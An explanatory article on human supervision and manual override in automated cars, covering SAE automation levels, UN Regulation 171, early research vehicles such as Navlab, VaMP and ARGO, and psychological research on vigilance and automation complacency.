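# Human supervision and manual override in self-driving cars, from the first research vehicles to today's driver assistance

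## What a human supervisor and an override are meant to do

The first self-driving cars were safe enough for public roads because a person sat in the driver's seat, watched the road and could take control at once by wheel, pedal or button. Companies that test driverless taxis have since used the same arrangement, as have makers of today's cars that steer themselves but still need an attentive driver. The person is a supervisor, who watches the automated system while it works and must step in when it errs. Taking control from the system is called an override, and the machine has to obey it.

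ARGO, a Lancia Thema that researchers at the University of Parma converted in the late 1990s, is a simple example. Cameras behind the windscreen found the painted lines, and a motor on the steering column kept the car between them. The ARGO Project's *Detailed analysis of an hour of automatic driving* lists four places where automatic steering stopped. In a pair of tunnels near Vicenza, and again after an overtaking manoeuvre when something hid the markings, the software switched back to manual and warned the driver. On two other stretches, a person switched the system off because the road had no lane markings. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University had the same problem on a drive across the United States, when they had to take the wheel for a while on newly paved road without lines.

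A rescue like this has five steps. First, the person must notice that something is off, perhaps that the lines have stopped or that the car is edging towards the verge. Second, they must understand what is happening, because a car that moves left may be giving a lorry room or may have lost the lane. Third, they must decide whether to wait, correct the steering or take over altogether. Fourth, they must act with hands and feet before the car runs out of room. Finally, the machine must give up control. ARGO's builders added separate hardware for this last step. The ARGO Project's *Images of ARGO* shows a cabin with two red buttons for when the car "isn't acting properly".

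In a modern car, the driver overrides the system mainly through the ordinary controls. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the international approval rules for systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises, counts any use of the brake, accelerator, transmission or steering to intervene as a driver override. Turning the wheel must never take more than 50 newtons of force, roughly the weight of five kilograms. Braking harder than the system cancels its speed control until the driver deliberately reactivates it, whereas pressing the accelerator only suspends it. An override can therefore be momentary, such as steering around a pothole while the automation keeps running. A takeover is the change from machine control to human control, whoever starts it. Engineers call any end of automated control a disengagement. All four of ARGO's stops were disengagements, though the person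 started only two of them.

### Who drives, who watches and who is the fallback

The usual way to describe how a human and an automated system divide the driving is by the six levels in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from SAE International, an association of engineers. The levels depend on who steers and controls speed, who watches the road and responds to it, and who or what is the fallback, which must bring the car to safety when the automation cannot continue.

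| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional automation | System | System | Person, when the car asks | Limited |
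| 4, high automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full automation | System | System | System | Wherever a typical driver could drive |

People often call both Level 1 and Level 2 driver assistance, although SAE uses that name only for Level 1. Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving, in which the system performs the whole driving task without supervision in the conditions it is designed for. A Level 4 car must also be able to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre on its own if something goes wrong, usually a controlled stop. In one of SAE's examples, the car switches on its hazard lights, pulls onto the shoulder, parks and calls for help.

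The levels record what the manufacturer intends, and no test can establish them. A car designed for Level 4 remains Level 4 during road tests, even while an employee called a safety driver sits at the controls ready to intervene. The safety driver has to watch as closely as any Level 2 driver. SAE International still counts the person in a Level 3 car as the fallback after that person has fallen asleep. The level therefore describes the job that the design assigns to the person, whether or not the person is doing it. Most problems with supervision arise when the person is not doing that job.

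### Watching the road and answering a request

The driver's job changes at Level 3. In SAE International's plain-language chart (2022), the instruction for Levels 1 and 2 is "You must constantly supervise", while for Level 3 it is "When the feature requests, you must drive".

SAE's term for what a Level 3 user needs is receptivity, which it illustrates with a fire alarm that people notice without having watched it. The user may look away from the road, provided that a takeover request, a signal from the car to resume driving within a set time, will reliably get their attention. They must also respond to faults that anyone would feel, such as a burst tyre dragging the car to one side, but SAE does not expect them to notice that the glass has fallen out of a door mirror. A Level 2 driver cannot rely on such a request. If adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set gap to the car in front, lets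 that gap shrink in a bend, the driver has to notice and brake.

The two jobs also differ in how much warning the person gets. In SAE's example of a radar sensor failing in a Level 3 car, the system detects the failure, issues a request to take over, and keeps driving, more slowly, for several seconds while the person gets ready. A Level 2 supervisor gets no such interval when the software misreads the road, because the car is already doing the wrong thing by the time there is anything to see. If the Level 3 user never responds, the vehicle may have a last resort, such as stopping in its lane with the hazard lights on, but SAE does not require one.

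How quickly the system must give up control also depends on its level. Up to Level 3, it must disengage as soon as the person asks, because the person may have felt something the automation does not monitor, such as a broken suspension part. At Levels 4 and 5, the system handles its own fallback, and SAE allows it to delay. A car halfway round a tight curve may hand over control gradually as the driver's steering becomes firmer. A car in a close high-speed convoy may leave the convoy first, since a human driver might be unable to hold such small gaps. Some of these vehicles have no driving controls, and a passenger who wants to get out may have only an emergency stop lever. An instant override makes sense where the designer trusts the person's judgement over the machine's at that moment, but that trust is no longer a safe assumption at the higher levels.

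### Which failures the machine can report

A takeover request can cover only problems the system detects. The errors that a supervisor has to catch fall into four groups, which differ a good deal in how easily the software can detect them.

Faults in computers, sensors and actuators (the motors and valves that move the steering and brakes) are the easiest to report. A computer can check, for example, whether a camera has stopped sending pictures. UN Regulation 171 requires approved systems to detect and respond to both electrical failures and non-electrical ones, such as a blocked or misaligned sensor. Systems still don't detect every fault. In another of SAE's examples, a sticking brake caliper makes a Level 2 car pull slightly to the left whenever it brakes, and the driver notices and corrects this.

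A human supervisor is also meant to handle situations the system was not designed for. Every system below Level 5 has an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its makers built it for. Leaving the domain can be obvious to the software, as when a motorway ends on the map, or it can happen gradually. SAE describes a Level 3 motorway feature that needs visible lane lines. If the lines disappear briefly, the feature uses a digital map or the path of the car ahead, and if the gap goes on too long, it prompts the person to take over. For driver assistance, UNECE requires the manufacturer to identify which limits its system can detect, document those it cannot, and satisfy the approval authority that the system is safe despite being unable to detect them. A car approved under this rule can therefore pass some of its limits without any signal, and the driver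 has to notice.

Perception errors are harder still to handle. The software mistakes a shadow or a seam in the tarmac for a lane line, or fails to register a pedestrian, and then steers according to that mistake, even though no component has broken. SAE's definition of a system failure excludes brief lapses of a Level 1 or 2 feature that come from the limits of its design, so a missed lane line may not count as a failure under the standard. Nothing prompts the car to warn anyone, because the sensors and programs that would have to raise the alarm are the ones that made the mistake. A second program can help. *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2018) describes a model that learns where a driving program tends to fail and alerts the driver in advance. Such a model may catch some perception errors without an outside observer, but it will miss others, and those are left for the supervisor.

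The last kind of error is a bad choice of manoeuvre. The software may detect every vehicle accurately and still pull into a gap that is too small, or brake so late that the driver behind has to swerve. It picked the option its own calculation favoured, so that calculation gives no sign of a mistake. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), a paper on cars in which one large neural network turns camera images into driving, lists unsafe gaps, harsh braking and late or abrupt manoeuvres among the most useful safety evidence for supervised systems, because they come before accidents. An attentive person in the car can recognise them, though often only once the manoeuvre has begun.

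Takeover requests therefore work best for broken parts and for limits that the designers foresaw. The system gives no warning of a large share of perception errors and poor driving decisions, so the supervisor has to spot them.

### Two seconds at 100 km/h

At 100 km/h a car travels 27.8 metres every second. If the supervisor takes two seconds from the first sign of trouble to start turning the wheel, the car travels about 56 metres in that time. That may not matter on an empty, straight road with the car well centred, because the margin for error is the room left on either side of the car.

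A car 1.8 metres wide, driving in the middle of a lane 3.5 metres wide, has 85 centimetres between each side and the line. If the steering goes wrong by about one degree, the car drifts sideways at half a metre per second and reaches the line after 1.7 seconds. A supervisor who needs two seconds to react starts to correct when the car is already 15 centimetres into the next lane, and it goes somewhat further before it comes back. At half that drift speed, the car takes 3.4 seconds to reach the line, so the same supervisor starts to correct 1.4 seconds before it gets there.

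A driver has less time to correct the car on a bend. If the car carries straight on where the road curves with a radius of 1,000 metres, a gentle motorway bend, its distance from the proper path grows with the square of the time: (speed × time)² ÷ (2 × radius). It crosses the line after about 1.5 seconds and is some 1.5 metres off course after two seconds.

The two seconds must cover everything up to the movement of the hands, and they begin only when the driver could have seen the first sign. If the driver is looking at the instrument panel for one second, the car travels another 28 metres before the driver can begin to notice the sign.

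Designers can give the driver more time to intervene by limiting how strongly the system can steer, because a weaker steering motor cannot move the car across a lane as fast. Regulation 171 lists this limit as one method of keeping the system controllable. It defines controllability as a measure of the probability that harm can be avoided once a hazardous condition occurs. The system's actions must stay controllable for the driver, with reaction time taken into account, even when the system fails or switches off.

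### The basic risk relation

The safety of a supervised car depends on two quantities:

harmful failures per hour = machine errors per hour × the chance that the person misses the error or acts too late

Only errors that would do harm if nobody intervened count here. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, use this product for test cars, treating the human and machine as one system. Koopman (2019) points out that the second factor must also include wrong reactions, such as a swerve into the neighbouring lane. The crash rate of a supervised car therefore measures the performance of the human and machine together. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* applies the same reasoning to Tesla's FSD (Supervised), a driver-assistance system whose safety depends on both the driving software and the owner's ability to monitor it and intervene.

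In an invented example, each of the five steps succeeds 99% of the time, given that the earlier ones did. All five then succeed about 95% of the time, so the supervisor fails to correct about one error in twenty. If the software makes one dangerous error every 10 hours, the car and supervisor together have a harmful failure about every 200 hours. If engineers cut the software's errors to one every 100 hours and the supervisor stays as reliable, harmful failures fall to one every 2,000 hours. But if long quiet stretches leave the supervisor catching only half of the errors, the rate returns to one every 200 hours.

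Koopman expects supervisors to become less reliable as the automation fails less often. People stay alert when software errs every few minutes, and software that almost never errs may be safe enough even with a fairly inattentive supervisor. Koopman calls the range between these the "valley of degraded supervision", where failures are still frequent enough to be dangerous but too rare to hold anyone's attention. The curves in Koopman's argument are hypothetical, and evidence about human attention is needed to determine how deep the valley is. If it exists, though, a low failure rate alone is the wrong target for a road test. Koopman and Osyk ask instead for a pattern of failures that a human can effectively supervise, and for a supervisor who is alert and able to manage the failures that occur. Koopman also warns against relaxing the rules for supervisors as the software matures. The rules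 probably need to become stricter until the automation alone is nearly as safe as an ordinary human driver.

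## How the research cars of 1986 to 1998 used a supervisor and an override

The research cars of the late 1980s and the 1990s had probably not reached Koopman's valley of degraded supervision. Their software often needed help, on some drives several times an hour, and the person in the driver's seat usually did part of the driving too. Three university groups left detailed records: Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, with its Navlab vehicles; the University of the Bundeswehr in Munich, with a van called VaMoRs and a Mercedes saloon called VaMP; and the University of Parma, with ARGO.

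Six years before VaMoRs went into public traffic, Ernst Dickmanns, the professor behind the Munich cars, proposed how a driver and a machine could divide the work. His paper *Computer Vision in Road Vehicles* (1986) described a series of systems that each take over more of the driving. The simplest steers along a marked lane at constant speed, which frees the driver's hands for other activities, but the driver must still look out for obstacles and slow down for bends and traffic. A more capable system also watches for obstacles and adjusts the speed, and Dickmanns thought the driver would then become a passenger. If this system met a situation it could not interpret, it might alert the driver and slow down to give the driver more time to react. If a stationary obstacle lay ahead and nobody took over, it should stop the car. The driver kept ultimate responsibility whenever person and machine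 shared the work.

The proposal resembles a modern takeover request with a minimal risk manoeuvre as the fallback. It works only if the car can detect that it has failed to interpret the scene, which turned out to be harder than following a lane.

### ALVINN and a measure of familiarity

One of the programs that steered Navlab, a modified Chevrolet van, was ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network). A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections between simple units. Pomerleau (1988, *ALVINN*) trained an early version on simulated pictures of roads. It took in a camera image and readings from a laser range finder, and output the direction the van should travel.

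Pomerleau later trained ALVINN on a person's driving instead of simulated roads. The person at the wheel taught the network before supervising it, and *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* reports that ALVINN could learn to control the van from less than five minutes of that person's driving.

A network trained this way produces a steering direction for any image, even one of a road very different from the road it was trained on, and the direction alone does not show whether it is reliable. Pomerleau's *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation* presents a way to estimate that reliability from the network's internal representation of the image.

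The camera image entered the network as a grid of 30 rows by 32 columns, or 960 brightness values. These passed through a much smaller middle layer, which could encode only features that recurred often in training, such as road edges and lane lines. Pomerleau added 960 more outputs and trained the network to redraw the original image there from the middle layer alone, while also producing the steering direction. On a familiar road, the redrawn image closely matched the original. At a fork or on an unfamiliar kind of road, it matched poorly because the middle layer could not encode the new features.

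Pomerleau measured the likeness by the correlation between the original image I and the redrawn image R:

ρ(I, R) = (mean of I × R − mean of I × mean of R) ÷ (σ of I × σ of R)

Here I × R is the point-by-point product of the two images, and σ is the standard deviation of an image's brightness values. A perfect copy gives ρ = 1, so Pomerleau used 1 − ρ as the reconstruction error. Correlation is unaffected by differences in overall brightness and contrast, which can vary even on the kind of road the network was trained on.

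The quarter-mile test road began as a single-lane path and widened into a two-lane street. Pomerleau compared the network's steering with a person's at each point. The steering error and the reconstruction error were strongly correlated (0.92). The network reconstructed the fork and the two-lane road poorly and steered wrongly at both.

Navlab's software used this estimate to set the van's speed, driving faster when the reconstruction error was low. Pomerleau also ran several networks side by side, each trained for a different kind of road, and let the one with the lowest error steer. With this setup, the van drove on one-, two- and four-lane roads at up to 30 miles per hour. Pomerleau pointed out that if the error was high in every network, none of them could handle the situation. That would have been a sensible time to call the driver, but Pomerleau did not describe using the estimate for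 this.

Familiarity is only an indirect measure of whether the network will steer correctly, though. A network might redraw an ordinary-looking road well and still steer badly on it. A strange object beside a familiar lane might also spoil the redrawn image without affecting the steering. Pomerleau was also concerned that making the middle layer store irrelevant details could harm the steering, but he had not seen this happen. The 0.92 figure comes from a single short stretch of road.

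### RALPH steers and the researchers brake

In July 1995 Pomerleau and Todd Jochem, then a doctoral student, crossed the United States in a Pontiac minivan called Navlab 5. *Back to the Future* (Crowe, 2015) contains Jochem's account of the project. Pomerleau had decided that ALVINN could not be made good enough for all roads and weather, so he wrote a replacement, RALPH (Rapidly Adapting Lateral Position Handler), in the first months of the year. A camera below the rear-view mirror supplied the images, and an electric motor turned the steering wheel.

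Pomerleau's *RALPH* (1995) divides steering into three steps. The program samples the camera image, finds the curvature of the road, and then finds how far the vehicle is from the centre of its lane. It combines the last two results into a steering command.

On the way from Pittsburgh to San Diego, RALPH steered for 2,797 of 2,849 miles, or 98.2%. The two researchers steered for the other 52 miles and worked the throttle and brake for the whole trip, according to Carnegie Mellon University Robotics Institute's *Navlab 5*. RALPH did not control how close the van came to the vehicle ahead, so it could not make one of the most dangerous mistakes a self-driving car can make. Controlling the speed also meant that the researchers had to keep looking at the road, so the drive does not show how well they would have watched with nothing to do.

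Besides new paving without lines, a low sun and shadows also made the researchers take the wheel, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015). *Look, Ma, No Hands* also explains that RALPH could follow painted lines, road edges, ruts, discoloured strips within the lane and even the position of the car in front. A worn road with faded paint might still have several of these, but fresh asphalt has neither paint nor ruts. Before the trip, Pomerleau was fairly confident that RALPH would work more than 90% of the time. The researchers expected it to fail on some roads, and one purpose of the trip was to collect data on a wide range of roads.

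RALPH ran on a portable platform called PANS (Portable Advanced Navigation Support), which drew its power from the cigarette lighter. Jochem, Pomerleau and colleagues (1995) report in *PANS* more than 6,000 miles of automatic steering with it in six months. Crowe lists safety monitoring among the platform's functions but does not explain what it checked or what happened when it found a fault. Jochem and Pomerleau are known to have used the steering wheel as an override.

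Their program, RALPH, could also compare its steering command with a human driver's steering and warn the driver if the car was drifting off the road. The two researchers later founded a company to sell a version of this warning system to drivers of commercial vehicles.

### VaMoRs, VaMP and a driver who was always in charge

VaMoRs carried military number plates, so the Munich group did not need a civil permit to test it on public roads, but it did need the consent of the officer responsible for licensing military vehicles. The officer followed the group's progress for six years before agreeing. In *Contributions to Visual Autonomous Driving*, Dickmanns dates the permission to 1992 and describes it as the first in the world for any kind of public road in ordinary traffic. The officer had appreciated the care of the safety crew, which was always on board, and testing the van alone was against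 the rules. VaMP received separate permission early in 1994.

VaMP needed two people, according to Dyna-Vision's *H.2.4 Sedan car VaMP 1993*, part of a website about the Munich work. A safety driver, "always in charge", sat at the wheel, and a computer operator sat behind. Unlike RALPH, VaMP's software controlled both direction and speed, using a motor on the steering axle and modified brake hydraulics. The safety driver did not have to touch the wheel or pedals, but set the desired speed, approved lane changes and could end automatic control at any time.

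In October 1994 the group demonstrated VaMP on a three-lane motorway near Paris. Cameras filmed the road ahead and behind, and when the software detected that the next lane was free, it requested the safety driver's approval to change lanes. The car moved over only after the driver had checked the traffic and approved by switching on the indicator.

VaMP needed the safety driver's approval to change lanes, whereas with an override the machine carries on unless the person objects. If the driver was distracted, VaMP would have stayed in its lane behind whatever was slowing it down. A steering error, however, would continue until the driver noticed and corrected it.

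After approving a lane change, the driver had to keep watching until it was over, because the traffic could change in the meantime. A lane change nominally took VaMP eight seconds, according to Dyna-Vision, and a car at 100 km/h covers about 220 metres in that time. Near Paris, VaMP was following a bus in the right-hand lane when the driver approved a move to the centre lane. VaMP began to accelerate, and the bus then started to move into the centre lane as well. The software detected this, eased off the throttle and followed the bus in the new lane. VaMP then requested a second lane change, which the driver also approved, and passed the bus.

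In November 1995 the group drove VaMP from Munich to Odense in Denmark with faster processors, but the new version of the vision system covered only the road ahead. The safety driver now had to decide when to change lanes, check behind for overtaking traffic and start the manoeuvre with the indicator. Near Paris, both the software and the driver had checked the lane, but on the way to Odense the software could not have detected a car that the driver missed in the mirror.

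Dyna-Vision's *A.3.8 Long distance drive VaMP 1995* reports more than 400 of these lane changes and more than 1,600 km of automatic driving during the drive, or roughly one lane change every 4 km. At the usual speeds of 80 to 130 km/h, the safety driver had something to do about every two or three minutes, even when the automation was working perfectly.

The safety driver also had to spot obstacles early, beyond the cameras' range, because the car needed a long distance to stop at high speed. On an open stretch in northern Germany, VaMP reached about 180 km/h, or 50 metres per second. Under hard braking, at 7 metres per second squared, a car needs almost 180 metres to stop from that speed, and a two-second delay adds another 100. After the drive, the group wanted its next system to resolve details the width of a lane marking at 250 to 300 metres.

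According to part of the log from this stretch, VaMP braked by itself from 120 to 60 km/h behind a lorry. The safety driver then raised the desired speed to 160 and, once the car had reached it, to 170 and 180. About a minute after the first of these changes, the log records a manual interruption. Dickmanns suggests that the driver may not have trusted the range of the vision system. If so, the driver intervened because they knew the cameras' range was limited, even though the software had made no visible mistake.

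VaMP needed no human support for about 95% of the distance the group tried to drive automatically, and it rarely strayed more than 20 centimetres from the centre of the lane. It drove more than 100 km without interruption five times, and the longest stretch was about 160 km. These five stretches total at most about 800 km, so at least about half of the automatic distance came in shorter stretches.

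Many of the shortest pieces were at roadworks, where German road crews lay yellow lines that take priority over the white ones beneath. Both looked the same in VaMP's black-and-white images, so the system could not distinguish them and switched off. An automatic reset restarted it, but it kept failing for the same reason until the safety driver took over and drove to the end of the roadworks. On ordinary road the same reset often restored automatic driving, so the driver had to recognise which situation the car was in.

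### Why the Munich group wanted error detection

Dyna-Vision lists six improvements that the group wanted after the Odense drive, including colour cameras to distinguish yellow lines from white ones and a stronger telephoto lens for high speed. The main conclusion was that the next system should evaluate the quality of its own results and detect errors at every level, from finding edges in an image through recognising and tracking objects to assessing the situation and choosing a manoeuvre.

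Each of those levels uses the results of the one before it. If the edge finder follows an old white line through roadworks, the tracking and steering can work as designed and still keep the car centred in the wrong lane. Checking the steering alone would not reveal the error, but checking the edges might reveal two conflicting sets of lines.

VaMP already had some protection against errors. Its software predicted what the next image should contain, used the difference to correct itself, and accepted a newly detected object only after confirming it in several images. The group still considered better error detection more important than the other improvements. Dickmanns also wanted the levels to exchange more information, to make an automatic reset more likely to succeed.

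In 1986 Dickmanns proposed a car that would alert the driver to situations it could not interpret. After 1,600 km of automatic driving, the ability to recognise such situations was still what his group most wanted to build. Until a car could do this, its safety driver had to detect errors at every level, using little more than the view through the windscreen.

### ARGO's buttons, pedal and joystick

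ARGO, like RALPH, automated only the steering, so its driver controlled the accelerator and brake. *The ARGO Autonomous Vehicle's Vision and Control Systems* (Broggi, Bertozzi and colleagues, 1999) left automatic speed control for a later vehicle.

The software converted each camera image into a view from above, assuming the road was flat, and searched it for bright stripes with darker road on both sides. It looked for each line near its position in the previous image. If another vehicle hid one line, the software could use the other line and the lane width it had learned, but it had no reference for steering if both lines were missing.

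ARGO's computer predicted where the car would be in 1.5 seconds and turned the wheel in proportion to that point's distance from the middle of the lane. According to the ARGO Project's *Control System*, the car's steering was no different from a human driver's up to about 90 or 95 km/h, but at higher speeds the car weaved within its lane. At those speeds, a supervisor had to distinguish this weaving from the start of a real lane departure.

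The ARGO Project's *Man-Machine Interface* describes three ways the driver could intervene in an emergency. The mildest was to adjust the driving parameters with the buttons on the control panel. The driver could also take over temporarily with a joystick that controlled the steering. To take over completely, the driver could press a pedal next to the clutch, use the panel buttons, or press an emergency button near the handbrake.

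Ordinary commands were deliberately harder to give than the emergency override, which needed only one movement of the foot on a pedal. For an ordinary command, the driver had to press two panel buttons at once, so a stray touch was less likely to start a lane change. A recorded voice confirmed each command, and a sound marked the end of a lane change. Making the override quicker makes sense because an unintended switch to manual steering is usually less dangerous than being unable to take over.

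### An hour between Vicenza and Ferrara

In June 1998 the Parma group took ARGO on a six-day tour of Italy. The car's computer recorded its speed, steering, lane changes and the driver's interventions, and saved images when it had difficulty finding the lane. The ARGO Project published a detailed record of one hour, from 7 to 8 pm on 2 June, which contains the four interruptions described earlier. For most of that hour ARGO kept its right-hand tyres about 80 centimetres from the line, except when it changed lanes.

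At the tunnels and after the overtaking manoeuvre, the software warned the driver of the problem, so the driver only had to respond in time. On the two unmarked stretches, people had to notice the missing lines themselves and realise that ARGO could not follow the road. They had more time on one of these stretches because roadworks had already slowed the car.

The same failure, in which the cameras could not find the lane, therefore ended in two ways. The record does not show whether the software would have warned the people on the unmarked stretches if they had waited. It also has no reaction times, so the driver's margin after each warning is unknown. The lane position in the log was wrong during all four interruptions because it came from the same cameras that had lost the lane.

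Light also caused some trouble, though ARGO evidently coped with a good deal of difficult light. Broggi and colleagues report that the sudden brightness at a tunnel exit overwhelmed the cameras for 100 to 200 milliseconds and made the images useless. At 100 km/h, a car travels three to six metres in that time. The images from the four interruptions also include a strong reflection. ARGO Project's *Environmental Conditions* therefore goes too far in claiming that the system could always extract the information it needed, even with the sun in front of the cameras.

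### How much of the tour was automatic

The ARGO Project published differing figures for how far the car drove itself. Its flyer gives the tour's length as about 2,000 km, with about 94% in automatic mode, but also gives an automatic distance of about 1,950 km, which would be nearer 98%. The figures for each leg in the project's *Statistical analysis of the tour* are lower.

| Leg | Distance, km | Automatic, % | Longest automatic stretch, km |
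|---|---|---|---|
| Parma to Turin | 245 | 93.3 | 23.4 |
| Turin to Pavia | 175 | 85.1 | 42.2 |
| Pavia to Ferrara | 340 | 86.4 | 54.3 |
| Ferrara to Ancona | 260 | 91.1 | 15.1 |
| Ancona to Rome | 365 | 91.0 | 20.8 |
| Rome to Florence | 280 | 95.4 | 30.6 |
| Florence to Parma | 195 | 95.1 | 25.9 |

The legs total 1,860 km, of which about 1,693 km, or 91%, were automatic. A simple average of the seven percentages is also 91%. This lower figure is better to use because anyone can check it against the legs.

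The remaining 9% includes manual driving where the software had made no error, so it is not a failure rate. Broggi and colleagues explain that the driver had to switch the system off at toll stations and in frequent queues on busy bypasses.

The longest automatic stretches are a better guide to the supervisor's job. Between Ferrara and Ancona, ARGO drove about 237 km automatically but never more than 15.1 km at a time, so that leg had at least 16 separate stretches. The same calculation for every leg gives at least 69 stretches for the whole tour, averaging no more than about 25 km. At ARGO's usual speed of almost 90 km/h, the driver took back the steering on average at least once every 17 minutes or so. The longest stretch, 54.3 km, lasted a little over half an hour.

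The three cars can't be ranked by their percentages, because the figures measure different things. RALPH's 98.2% and ARGO's 91% cover steering on very different roads, while VaMP's 95% also includes speed control, but with a driver choosing every lane change. None of the figures includes errors that a supervisor noticed late or missed. They give some idea of how often a person needed to intervene, but none of the three groups reported how reliably the person did so.

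### When ARGO supervised the driver

In ARGO's "supervised driving" mode, the person drove and the machine supervised, the reverse of what the phrase means today. This was close to the project's original purpose of improving road safety by monitoring the driver. According to the ARGO Project's *The Output System*, the car sounded a warning when, for example, it was too close to the vehicle ahead or its position in the lane was unsafe.

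The project's documents differ on what happened next. In the list of driving modes on its website, the ARGO Project states that the system warned the driver and, in a dangerous situation, took control of the vehicle to keep it safe. The flyer also states that the system took control. Broggi and colleagues mention only warnings when they define the mode, but elsewhere in the same article they write that the system could "even take control". Because the computer could move only the steering wheel, it could at most have steered the car back into its lane and could not have braked for the vehicle ahead.

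Dickmanns had argued against such interventions in 1986. He reasoned that a driver who selects a monitoring mode has chosen to stay in command, so the driver should carry full responsibility and the machine should take no control action. He wanted this rule mainly to keep the legal position clear. He also expected drivers to find frequent warnings a nuisance if the thresholds were too cautious, and proposed letting drivers adjust them within a safe range. The car would carry a recorder like an aircraft's, which would preserve the last seconds or minutes of selected signals to help establish what had happened in an accident.

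## What experiments up to 1999 found about people supervising automation

The groups in Pittsburgh, Munich and Parma recorded how far their cars could drive without help, but not how well the people in the driver's seat were watching. Psychologists had been studying how well people monitor automation in control rooms, cockpits and simulators. Their results suggest that people are poorly suited to watching a machine that rarely makes mistakes.

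### Bainbridge's argument

The classic argument about people supervising automation is in Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants, where control-room operators step in when the automatic equipment can't handle a situation.

The argument begins with the designer, who may consider people unreliable and so automate as much as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection of tasks. The operator must also check that the automatic system is working and take over when it isn't.

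Taking over requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth actions. After a long period of only watching, the same operator may overshoot the target and swing back and forth around it, as inexperienced operators do. The operator then can't easily tell whether an odd response comes from the fault or from their clumsy correction. Something has usually gone wrong by the time a person has to take over, so the operator needs more skill than usual.

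Knowledge also fades, because people remember best what they use often. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. In *Behavioural impacts of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Brookhuis, de Waard and Janssen (2001) extend this concern to future drivers. The concern hardly applied to the people in the research cars, who had learned to drive in ordinary cars.

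An operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the process, which Bainbridge calls "working storage". It contains predictions and decisions that will be useful later, and takes time to build. Manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly can't do this, and must act on very little information.

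Laboratory studies had shown that even a highly motivated person can't watch something effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Bainbridge concluded that an automatic alarm has to detect rare faults, which leaves open who will notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

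Supervision is also difficult when a computer has replaced a person because it makes better decisions. The operator can't check those decisions as fast as the computer makes them, and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge argues that this job is impossible if human judgement was not good enough for the task in the first place.

The half-hour limit was probably not a serious problem in the research cars, because their drivers usually had something to do well before then. Supervising a car that drove for hours without any action from the driver would be much more like the conditions in the laboratory studies.

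Drivers also have much less time to respond than most plant operators. Bainbridge thought that people could shut down a process by hand if it could safely be left for several minutes while they worked out what was happening. She argued that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that engineers should not build the process if they can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. A car that drifts out of its lane in under two seconds seems to be such a case. Bainbridge also thought that thoroughly practised responses can give people more time in somewhat slower failures, and for most drivers braking is such a response.

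### Vigilance, complacency and awareness

A supervisor can fail to prevent an accident for several reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with another. Bainbridge's half-hour limit concerns vigilance loss, the decline in a person's ability to detect rare events as they keep watching. It can affect even people who don't trust the machine at all. Brookhuis and colleagues cite several studies in which people monitoring a system for faults over long periods had a high workload, even though the task required little thinking.

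Automation complacency means checking a system less after seeing it work well. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (2021), from the American research organisation MITRE, gives an aviation definition that refers to an "unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". A complacent person may be wide awake and busy with something else.

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh report what they call the first empirical evidence that complacency affects performance. In two experiments, 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants were supposed to notice.

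For some participants, the automated routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between high and low every 10 minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine stayed constant were substantially worse at noticing its failures than those whose routine kept changing.

The researchers also tested people whose only task was to monitor the system. These people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability was constant. Fatigue from watching would have affected them too, so the poor detection in the main task probably came from how people divided their attention. They seem to have given the automatic routine less attention when they had other work and no reason to expect a change.

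A driver-assistance system creates a similar choice, because a driver who no longer has to steer can look at a phone or talk to a passenger. According to a later analysis, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, complacency affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not overcome it. Brookhuis and colleagues describe a more promising approach, in which the system temporarily hands control back to the person at a suitable moment. This improved people's detection of failures after the automation resumed. Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to make the machine fail more often on purpose, because the operator would stop trusting it.

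Losing situation awareness means losing track of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. In *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues treat this as a problem of automation separate from complacency. A driver may be looking at the road and still not know whether the car has detected the lorry ahead or is about to change lanes. Such a driver might notice a problem at once but need several seconds to understand it.

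Researchers often describe a person in this state as "out of the loop", but Louw, Merat and Jamson (2014), in *Engaging with highly automated driving*, point out that the term is unclear. Being in the loop could mean paying attention to the driving task, physically controlling the car, or both. The difference matters in a supervised car because the driver is supposed to pay attention without physically controlling it.

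### When the gap to the car ahead closes

In 1997, Stanton, Young and McCaulder tested drivers who had to reclaim control from a failing adaptive cruise control, and found that the system made them less safe. But in a later study described by NHTSA, the US road safety agency, sixty people drove for 35 minutes in a simulator while the vehicle ahead braked mildly eight times, moderately four times and severely twice. The cruise control could handle everything except the two severe cases, in which drivers were no less safe with the system than without it.

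The later study compared ways of warning the driver, such as a sound or a vibrating seat together with a visual symbol. The warnings may explain much of the difference, since a driver whose cruise control fails silently has to discover the failure before responding to it.

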